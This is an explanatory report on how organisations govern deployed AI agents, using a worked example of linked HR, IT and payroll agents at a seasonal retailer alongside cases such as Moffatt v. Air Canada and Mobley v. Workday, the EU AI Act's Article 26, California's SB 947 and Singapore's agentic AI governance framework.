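# How organisations control deployed AI agents: shared responsibility, staged testing and internal culture

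## What AI agents do inside organisations, and why people still have to control them

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to instructions. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write software, and some now let them reset passwords, change records and grant access to internal systems. Because agents can do these things without a person carrying out each step, the organisation has to decide who may set them up, who watches them and who can stop them. Controlling deployed agents includes making these decisions as well as building restrictions into the software.

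### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans, in the sense that it produces text that would count as a plan if a person had written it, whether or not the model understands it. The harness is the software that runs the loop, turning the model's text into actions and feeding the outcomes back as new text. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model its tools, such as a database connection or a memory of earlier steps.

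A chatbot can run on the same model as an agent, but a person decides what to do with its answers, so ordinary use includes a human check. In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps in advance. One step may call a language model, for instance to extract a start date from a contract, but the order of the steps doesn't change. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, which lets it handle cases nobody programmed but also makes its behaviour harder to predict. The harness can pause the loop and wait for a person's approval. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do between these pauses, which is largely the organisation's choice.

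A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass work or information to each other. The link may be a written message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and edit. Three agents in three departments do not form a multi-agent system if nothing passes between them. Links can also arise unplanned. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

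### Three agents and 3,000 seasonal staff

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), gives hiring as a natural place for linked agents. Departments automate their own work separately, but an agent that processes new staff for human resources (HR) has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and pay. For example, an invented retailer takes on 3,000 seasonal staff in one month of 160 working hours, using one agent each for HR records, IT access and payroll. If each new hire takes 20 actions, the agents perform 60,000 actions in the month, or 375 an hour, roughly one every ten seconds.

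Three agents handle the steps between a new till assistant's contract and first pay. The HR agent takes seven actions: it opens the signed contract, searches for an existing record of the same person, creates a record, enters the job code and store, enters the start and end dates, files the identity documents, and tells the other two agents that the record is ready. The IT agent takes another seven: it reads the HR record, creates a login, adds the login to the store's staff group, grants access to the till system at the level the job code allows, grants access to the rota app, sets the login to expire with the contract, and sends the details to the store manager.

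The payroll agent handles the remaining six tasks. It reads the HR record, creates a payroll entry, fills in bank and tax details, and sets the hourly rate from the job code. At the end of the month, it collects the hours worked from the rota system and releases the payment.

A fixed workflow could do most of this for a routine case, but agents are more useful when a case doesn't follow the usual pattern. For example, if the search finds a record from last winter, a workflow that always creates a new record will produce a duplicate unless its programmer foresaw returning staff. The HR agent can notice the match and reopen the old record.

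### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Suppose a person returning to a store as a till assistant was a shift supervisor last winter. The HR agent is told to keep the old job code until the store manager confirms the new one, and to write "role unconfirmed" in the notes field. The IT agent is told to grant whatever access the job code allows. Both sets of instructions were sensible while an HR clerk read each record before passing it to IT. If the two agents are linked directly, the till assistant receives a supervisor's login that can approve refunds. The payroll agent reads the same code and sets a supervisor's wage.

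Each of the three agents followed its instructions, and each would pass if tested alone. Comparing the IT entry with the payroll entry would not reveal the problem either, because both came from the same job code. Reid and colleagues made the general point in a 2025 report: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In this case, the HR agent was safe on the assumption that someone would read the notes, but no one did once it was connected to the IT agent.

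Permissions, the most familiar technical limit, do not stop this, because the IT agent must be able to create supervisor logins for the seasonal staff who really are supervisors. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the vendor Kovant, describes the same problem in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). He argues that many of the new risks come from agents performing valid actions in the wrong context. An agent allowed to query customers' preferences, for example, should see only one customer's data while it books that customer's trip. He also proposes technical remedies, namely permissions that change with the task and controls outside the agent that interrupt invalid activity.

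Such a limit would work for the retailer. Engineers could quickly write a rule that blocks every supervisor login while the notes field reads "role unconfirmed". But somebody first has to notice that the notes field matters, which requires knowing how HR handles returning staff and what IT does with a job code, and that knowledge is split between the two departments.

At this scale, this kind of fault is more serious than an ordinary slip. For illustration, if each action goes right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 actions for one hire go right is 0.999 to the power of 20, or about 98%. About 60 of the 3,000 hires would then contain at least one error, and those errors would be scattered and of many kinds. With the stale job code, however, if 300 of the hires are former supervisors returning to a lower job, the same instructions can produce the same wrong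 result 300 times. Reid and colleagues see no counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently, where one clerk's misreading tends to stay with that clerk.

They argue that much of what organisations know about managing people also applies to agents. Firms already restrict each role to the permissions it needs, stop one person from both starting and approving an important transaction, and keep records for auditors. But organisations can't rely on agents working at human pace, or on deterrents such as dismissal, which have no effect on a software agent. They conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on it.

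In the example, that duty falls first on the retailer as the deployer, which is the organisation that puts an agent to use, whether it built the agent or bought it. Many companies get agents from suppliers, through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents. The supplier of a payroll agent may understand how it works better than the retailer does, but the retailer connected the payroll agent to the HR agent and can disconnect it.

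Human oversight is the ability of assigned people to understand, check, stop and reverse what an agent does. A payroll clerk who can see a wrong wage but cannot stop the agent has only part of that ability. IT can reverse some actions in moments, such as granting a login, but money that has reached someone's bank account is much harder to get back. At 375 actions an hour, the agents may act faster than the assigned people can check.

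### How far companies had gone by late 2026

The best-documented recent figures on agents come from an online survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and covered 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. The questionnaire essentially defined agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

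Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure was 22%, almost unchanged. Use within any single function was much less common. IT had the highest share, at 12% of all respondents, followed by knowledge management at 11%, and manufacturing had the lowest, at 3%. These figures are based on respondents' accounts of their employers, so they show how widespread deployment seems to people inside the organisations rather than how many agents are running.

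Estimates of general AI use can vary widely with the survey method. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two estimates for US firms in late 2025, 18% and 78%. The lower estimate counts every firm equally, while the higher one gives more weight to firms with more employees. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) adds that surveys asking senior executives about a whole firm find more use than surveys that capture use by particular workers or functions. McKinsey's 40% therefore reflects how staff at large organisations see their own organisations, and is not an estimate of the share of all businesses that run agents.

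Linked agents like the retailer's are rarer, though the evidence conflicts on how rare. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15% of 501 senior US business leaders, surveyed between April and June 2026, had scaled and orchestrated multi-agent deployments. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups at about the same time, had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. These findings can both be true, because a coding tool that hands parts of a job to helper agents is a multi-agent system even if only the software department uses it. The Gradient Institute also consulted only a selection of firms and did not claim that they represented the economy. The retailer seems to have gone beyond common practice in 2026, but large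 companies have clear reasons to do the same.

It is even less certain how much freedom companies give their systems. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half said that their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. PYMNTS, a business news and research company, reported in November 2026 that only 20% of large US companies would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, because Vanson Bourne also counted chatbots, predictive software and older process automation. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.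 Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

### What organisational controls are meant to catch

Divided responsibility is meant to prevent confusion over ownership. Several departments, typically legal, compliance, HR and IT, hold defined duties and powers over the same agents. This is particularly useful for catching faults that no single department can see. For example, HR staff know that a returning worker's job code may be out of date, while IT staff know what the code unlocks. If both departments must agree to the link between their agents, someone has a chance to ask what happens when a role is unconfirmed. A permission list would not prompt that discussion, because it only sets what the IT agent can do.

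Organisations test agents before release to find other faults that nobody foresaw. Much of this testing takes place in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from live systems, data and people. The retailer's sandbox might hold an HR database of invented employees, a dummy till system and a payroll system that prints payslips but moves no money. Running a few hundred invented hires through all three agents together could expose the problem with supervisor logins before any real employee received one. The test would catch it only if the invented employees included people returning to a different job. Gaps like this are one reason why agents that pass their tests may still fail in real use.

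Once somebody has noticed a fault, the response depends on safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. Imagine that in the first week, a store manager sees a new till assistant approving refunds, with 2,000 hires still to process and the shops short of staff. Engineers can give her a button that stops the agents, but whether she presses it, and whether her superiors back her when the hiring falls behind, depends on how the company has treated people who held up work before.

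## What legal, compliance, HR and IT each have to do

A company has to decide for itself how to divide the work of controlling AI agents among its departments. One fault can involve several of them. For example, a store manager might see a new till assistant approving refunds because an error in an HR record passed through an IT access rule, and the same error will end up in a payslip. No statute specifies which department should have stopped it. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI systems, puts its duties on the deployer as a whole. Article 26 lists these duties and, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it arranges human oversight.

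The practical approach is to give each duty to the department that already knows enough to carry it out. Lawyers know the company's obligations to others, and compliance staff know what proof an inspector or a court will want. HR knows the people the records describe, and IT knows what the software can access. Who has the final say over a release is a separate question, because a department can do its share well and still have no power to delay a launch.

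### Legal: what the company answers for

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for an automated system concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt spent about 1,600 Canadian dollars on two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

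Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website. He also found that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, because a customer has no reason to know that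 one part of a site is accurate and another is not. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

The ruling carries limited weight because it came from a tribunal and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court decision. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how its chatbot worked, so the reasoning does not depend on language models. This may make the ruling easier to apply elsewhere, because a judge would not need a new theory of AI to reach the same result. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on liability for pre-programmed automated tools.

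An agent can create this and other kinds of liability. If the retailer's HR agent tells a returning worker in writing that she will earn a supervisor's wage, and she turns down another job because of it, her claim would resemble Moffatt's. If the payroll agent underpays her, she has an easier case, because her contract already sets what the retailer owes her.

The retailer owes her the right wage even if a supplier's software caused the error. Its contract with the supplier only affects how much of the loss it can recover afterwards, so the legal team has to settle those terms before release. The contract can also cover what other departments will need in an emergency. IT will want notice before the supplier replaces the underlying language model, and access to the supplier's records of what the agent did. Payroll will want a telephone number that someone at the supplier answers on the night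 before payday.

The lawyers are also responsible for data protection. The three agents handle identity documents, tax details and bank accounts, and EU law requires a written contract with any supplier that processes such data on the company's behalf. It also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The lawyers can help most by listing the data each agent may read. The IT agent needs a name, a store, a job code and an end date. It doesn't need a bank account number, and engineers can block that field once they know this.

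After release, the legal team monitors complaints, changes to the supplier's terms and new rulings. Without lawyers, a company may not notice that its agent is making promises that contradict its written policies. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's web page, and an employee noted the problem only after a customer sent in a screenshot.

### Compliance: turning duties into checks

Air Canada also argued that its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, protected it, but Rivers rejected this defence because the airline never produced the relevant part. Compliance's job includes keeping that sort of proof and turning broadly worded duties into tasks that a particular person does on a particular day. For instance, "monitor the payroll agent" might become a named clerk's weekly task of comparing 50 new payroll entries with the signed contracts and recording the result.

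Article 26 of the AI Act sets out specific duties that apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment. The Act does not mention departments, so the division below is one that a company could adopt.

| Paragraph of Article 26 | What the deployer must do | Department best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the system according to its instructions | IT, which controls the settings |
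| 2 | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | HR, together with the managers of those people |
| 3 | Meet its other legal duties as well, since Article 26 does not replace them | Legal |
| 4 | Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls the data | HR, for data about staff |
| 5 | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report risks and serious incidents | IT monitors and suspends; compliance reports |
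| 6 | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | IT stores them; compliance checks that they exist |
| 7 | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | HR |
| 8 | If it is a public body, meet the EU registration rules | Compliance |
| 9 | Use the supplier's information in any data protection impact assessment the law requires | Legal |
| 10 | If it is a police body, obtain authorisation for certain searches that use biometric identification | Legal |
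| 11 | Tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | HR, for applicants and staff |
| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities | Compliance |

Article 14, on the design of high-risk systems, sets out what the overseers in Article 26(2) must be able to do. Article 26(5) is the hardest paragraph to divide between departments, because one event can involve three of them within an hour. IT notices that something is wrong, a lawyer has to judge whether it is a serious incident, and compliance has to inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act requires the deployer to do this "immediately", which leaves little time to look up who is responsible.

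The Act defines "serious incident" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the law, the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A screening tool that unlawfully rejected older applicants might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but a till assistant with a supervisor's login probably would not qualify under any category.

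Compliance also has to establish whether the company is a provider, a deployer or both. The Act defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own HR agent on a bought language model can therefore be both provider and deployer. Providers of high-risk systems have many more duties than deployers.

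Article 26 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these include employment. For high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

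If a system was already in use before the new date, the Act will apply to its operator only if the design changes significantly from that date on, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore buy a high-risk hiring agent in 2026, leave its design alone and remain outside Article 26 for years. But suppliers update agents often, and companies may well disagree with regulators over whether a new language model inside an old product counts as a significant change. Compliance should keep a dated record of each version, since the company's legal position may depend on it.

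Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

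After release, compliance checks samples of the agent's work, confirms that the logs still exist and watches for changes in the agent's purpose. Without these checks, a company that behaved properly may be unable to prove it. For example, if the retailer's system overwrites its logs every 30 days and a worker complains in April about her December wage, nobody can reconstruct which job code the payroll agent read.

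### HR: the people an agent affects and the people who watch it

HR staff know what a record means for the person it describes, as the stale job codes showed. Before release, they should therefore list every employment decision an agent makes or influences, including those nobody intended it to influence.

The largest current lawsuit on this subject is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells HR and payroll software that more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports his claim that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. The case concerns functions that compare the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement, grade how well an application fits, and search an employer's database for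 earlier candidates to suggest. Workday denies discriminating, and its spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that the tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the case relies on disparate impact, a legal theory based on whether a practice produces significantly worse outcomes for a protected group. President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against federal use of the theory, but private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

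Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's early attempts to end the case in 2024, although she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age claims to join, and more than 15,000 have done so. In her order of 22 June 2026, summarised in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she let the claims under California law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim based on proxies, meaning facts that may indicate illness, such as a gap in employment. She dismissed another plaintiff's race claim on procedural grounds.

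In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of a group that could include millions of applicants. They argued that the case's cost and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to disband the group with age claims. She has not ruled on either request, and a hearing on class status is due in March 2027. Some coverage, including ITPro's, gave the impression that she had already approved a class action. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

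The dispute over class status matters to employers because it concerns who controls the outcome. The plaintiffs contend that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can answer the question once for everybody. Workday replies that each customer configures and uses the software differently and makes its own decisions. If Lin accepts this, rejected applicants will have more reason to examine employers' own settings, and an HR department that cannot explain how it set up its tool will be in a weak position. A ruling against Workday would not clear the employers either. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that lawsuits over employers' use of such tools have been rare so far, possibly because many applicants do not know that employers use them.

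The retailer's agents start work after a person has chosen the new hire, so they do not screen anyone. But the HR agent already searches for people who worked there last winter. If a manager asks it to suggest the best of them for this year, it becomes a selection tool much like the third Workday function. Favouring last year's staff could also reproduce any imbalance in last year's hiring. HR should treat such a request as a new use and compare outcomes for different groups before approving it.

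California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on an automated decision system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 as part of a package of worker protection laws, as ABC News reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm, wrote before the signing that the bill covered public and private employers of any size. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), although some legal commentary gives 1 January.

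If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A reviewer finds in the employee's file that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. If an employer does dismiss a worker, it must give her a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must also tell her whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

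This law is weaker than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the earlier bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and would have protected contractors as well as employees. Much of the new law also depends on the word "primarily". An employer that can describe the software's output as one factor among several may not have to corroborate the decision or notify the worker. HR departments will have to decide in advance what counts as primary reliance, because managers under pressure will tend to choose the answer that involves less work.

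The law covers systems that produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 947* (2026), written while the bill was still changing, described them as typically predictive AI. An agent can fall within that definition even if nobody planned to use it that way. The retailer's payroll agent reads hours from the rota system every month, and a manager could easily ask it which seasonal workers miss the most shifts, then dismiss those at the top of its list.

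HR also has to talk to staff before an agent changes their work. Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. It does not create a general right to be consulted, but the Act lets EU countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. Employers have practical reasons to consult even where no law requires it, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia found in 2025. The bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer telephone calls, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal.

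In August 2025 the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It acknowledged that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The two accounts of call volumes conflict, so outsiders can't judge how well the bot worked, but the staff answering the calls were the people best able to correct the bank's assessment of the workload. From 2027, a Californian law signed with SB 947 will require employers to state in mass layoff notices which job functions they are automating and with what type of technology. The law's threshold for a mass layoff is 50 employees, so it would not cover a cut of 45.

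HR's remaining task is to prepare the people who oversee the agents. A payroll clerk who checks wages for the retailer needs to know what "role unconfirmed" means and have enough time for the checks. Her manager also has to confirm that she may stop a payment. If HR expects her to fit the checks around her old job, she will be the overseer in title but won't be able to do the work properly. After release, HR watches for wrong roles, disputed wages and complaints from overseers that they can't keep up.

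### IT and security: accounts, permissions, logs and a way to stop

IT staff know what an agent can access, which may be far more than its business owner believes. They should start by giving each agent its own account. If the HR agent used an HR clerk's login, the retailer's system would record the agent's entries under the clerk's name, seven for each of 3,000 people, or 21,000 in a month. Investigators could not separate her mistakes from the agent's, and IT could not block the agent's access without blocking hers.

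Permissions come next, and the useful ones depend on knowledge from other departments. IT can't forbid all supervisor logins, but if HR has confirmed 100 seasonal supervisors, engineers can block the 101st login until a person reviews it. This limit stops the stale job codes from producing 300 wrong logins unnoticed, though it doesn't identify which logins are wrong. It requires one number from HR and a few lines of code.

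The payroll agent has a more basic problem, because it both enters a worker's bank details and later releases the payment. Most finance departments would not let one employee do both. A false account number, whether from a mistake or a forged document, could pass through both steps unchecked. The retailer could leave the data entry to the agent and have a payroll manager release the money. Compliance would know the old rule about separating duties, but only IT can see that the agent's account has both permissions.

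Logs have to record why an agent acted as well as what it did, because an entry such as "supervisor login created" is of little use by itself. An investigator needs the time, the agent's account, the version of the model and its instructions, the data it read and the result. The log should also preserve the job code and the notes field as they stood when the agent acted, because a store manager may later correct the record and remove the evidence. Article 26 requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for seasonal work. If a worker hired in November complains in June, the logs from the hiring could already be deleted. Keeping everything forever conflicts with data protection law, so legal has to set a retention period that covers likely claims.

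Stopping linked agents is harder than stopping one. If an engineer switches off the HR agent, the IT and payroll agents will keep processing the records it has already sent. At 375 actions an hour, the agents will take another 125 actions during a 20-minute search for somebody with the authority to stop all three. The retailer needs a written shutdown sequence that starts with payments, which are the hardest to reverse. IT should rehearse the shutdown on a half-finished batch before release, and agree with HR how people will complete the remaining cases by hand. Without that plan, stopping the agents also stops hiring, so managers will hesitate to do it.

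After an agent is released, IT watches for unusual volumes of activity, repeated failures, new permissions and supplier updates. If IT isn't involved, departments can connect agents on their own, and the company may lose track of which agents are running.

### Which duties apply to the seasonal hires

Suppose the retailer has stores in both the EU and California. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems used to recruit and select people, to make decisions about working terms, promotion and dismissal, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and to monitor performance. The three agents probably fall outside it, because they mostly take terms that people have already agreed and copy them into other systems. The payroll agent comes closest to being covered because it sets an hourly rate, but it looks the rate up from a job code and has no discretion. The lawyers should write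 this reasoning down. It would no longer hold if someone asked an agent to choose whom to rehire or to assign shifts according to past performance.

| Department | Before release | After release | Duties that apply | Duties that do not apply to the agents as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Supplier contracts; a list of the data each agent may read; written reasons why the agents are not high-risk | Complaints from new hires; changes to suppliers' terms | Paying the agreed wage; data protection law; possible liability for wrong information given to hires | Article 26's rule on impact assessments; bias claims about screening, as in *Mobley* |
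| Compliance | A named person and a record for each check; a dated list of agent versions | Samples compared with signed contracts; any new use of an agent | Keeping proof that the company follows data protection and wage rules | Article 26's incident reports, which start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk employment systems |
| HR | Confirmed job codes for returning staff; trained overseers with time for the work | Wrong roles and wages; overseers who can't keep up | AI literacy measures under Article 4; any national rules on informing or consulting staff | Article 26's notices to workers; SB 947, unless an agent's output leads to discipline or dismissal |
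| IT and security | A separate account for each agent; a cap on supervisor logins; a rehearsed shutdown | Unusual volumes; new permissions; supplier updates | Security of personal data | Article 26's six-month minimum for logs, though the retailer has its own reasons to keep them |

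## How a shared decision to deploy is made, and how it fails

Somebody has to decide whether the agents may start work, even when legal, compliance, HR and IT each know their duties. A company can make that decision in six steps: a department asks to use the agents, a reviewer grades the risk, each function examines the proposed use, one named person takes responsibility for it, the company records its decision with conditions, and it reconsiders that decision after later changes.

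The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, covers most of these steps. It is guidance rather than law, and it recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks at the planning stage, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and give users what they need to act responsibly. The minister Josephine Teo launched the first version in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the framework is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Version 1.5 followed in May, after more than 60 companies had commented, and added material on linked agents and on reviewing changes.

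### From a request to a recorded decision

The request should describe linked agents as one system. If HR, IT and payroll each submit a form for their own agent, the reviewers will see three small requests, and nobody will examine how an old job code from HR could determine an employee's login and wage. Requiring each form to list the other agents and systems that act on what the agent writes can prevent this. IMDA also recommends a central register of agents, so that a company knows which ones it has and can remove those it no longer needs.

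The request stage is also the easiest time to ask whether the job needs an agent, since a fixed workflow suits some uses better. The retailer could use a fixed workflow for new staff and keep the HR agent for returning staff, whose records need more care.

A reviewer then assigns a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny the request gets. IMDA defines risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the harm it would do. The harm depends on the field of use, the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Failure becomes more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks, exposure to outside systems, a supplier that reveals little about its product, and several agents acting on each other's output. The framework sets no thresholds, so each company has to set its own.

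One of IMDA's case studies shows how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, did this. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before release, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries without an engineer. These make up 60% of requests, and a reviewer checks a sample of them in biweekly audits. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to permissions. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives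 no error rates, so outsiders can't judge whether it put requests in the right groups.

The same three questions would sort some of the retailer's actions like this:

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Can a person review each one? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access to the rota app | Small | Yes, in moments | No, there are 3,000 | Low: the agent acts and a reviewer checks samples |
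| Reopen a returning worker's record | An old job code may spread to a login and a wage | Yes, until other agents have used it | Yes, for returning staff only | Middle: a person approves |
| Grant a supervisor's till access | The wrong person can approve refunds | The login, yes; refunds already paid, often not | Yes, there should be about 100 | Middle: a person approves |
| Release the month's wages | Wrong or fraudulent payments | With difficulty | Yes, as one batch | High: a person does it |

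A system's tier depends heavily on how the company labels each action. Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier and changes to permissions in its highest, and a supervisor's login could count as either. The company also has to decide how to combine the grades. Most of the 20 actions per hire are easy to undo, so an average would put the whole system in a low tier and hide the risk of the payment. Three researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), warn against this kind of averaging in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They argue that low grades elsewhere should never offset access to payments or the power to take irreversible actions. It is safer to give the whole system the tier of its riskiest action.

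The tier then determines who reviews the request. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, grades its agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top go through an enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. At every tier, each reviewer should approve, approve with stated conditions, or object with reasons, in writing. If silence counts as approval, nobody can tell from the record whether a lawyer found nothing wrong or never opened the file.

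IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among four groups, with no separate legal, compliance or HR group. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and try to break them. Users follow the policies and report faults. IMDA presents this division as an illustration, and the leaders can include heads of department, but a company that copied it could approve the retailer's agents without asking anyone who knows what "role unconfirmed" means.

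PwC Singapore's arrangement, also in the framework, is more specific. The firm uses three linked agents to draft the research sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the tool and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A technology risk team advises on security, compliance and access rights. A team called the AI Factory builds the agents, watches for changes to the underlying models and manages updates, so it is clear which team should notice if a model update makes the drafts worse. The specialists who asked for a draft check it before they rely on it, which makes PwC's task easier than the retailer's.

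The retailer needs one named person who is accountable for the configuration and behaviour of all three agents. IMDA is less strict and would allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a department, or even to a supervising agent. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the researcher Emma Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports similar advice from researchers that each agent should have a named human manager.

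Wiles's research supports her insistence that a person be responsible. She and her colleagues surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart. The team also ran an experiment, described in MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. The results suggest that treating agents as fellow employees shifts accountability away from people. If a chart gives a "payroll agent" its own box, staff may assume that the agent, rather than a person, is responsible.

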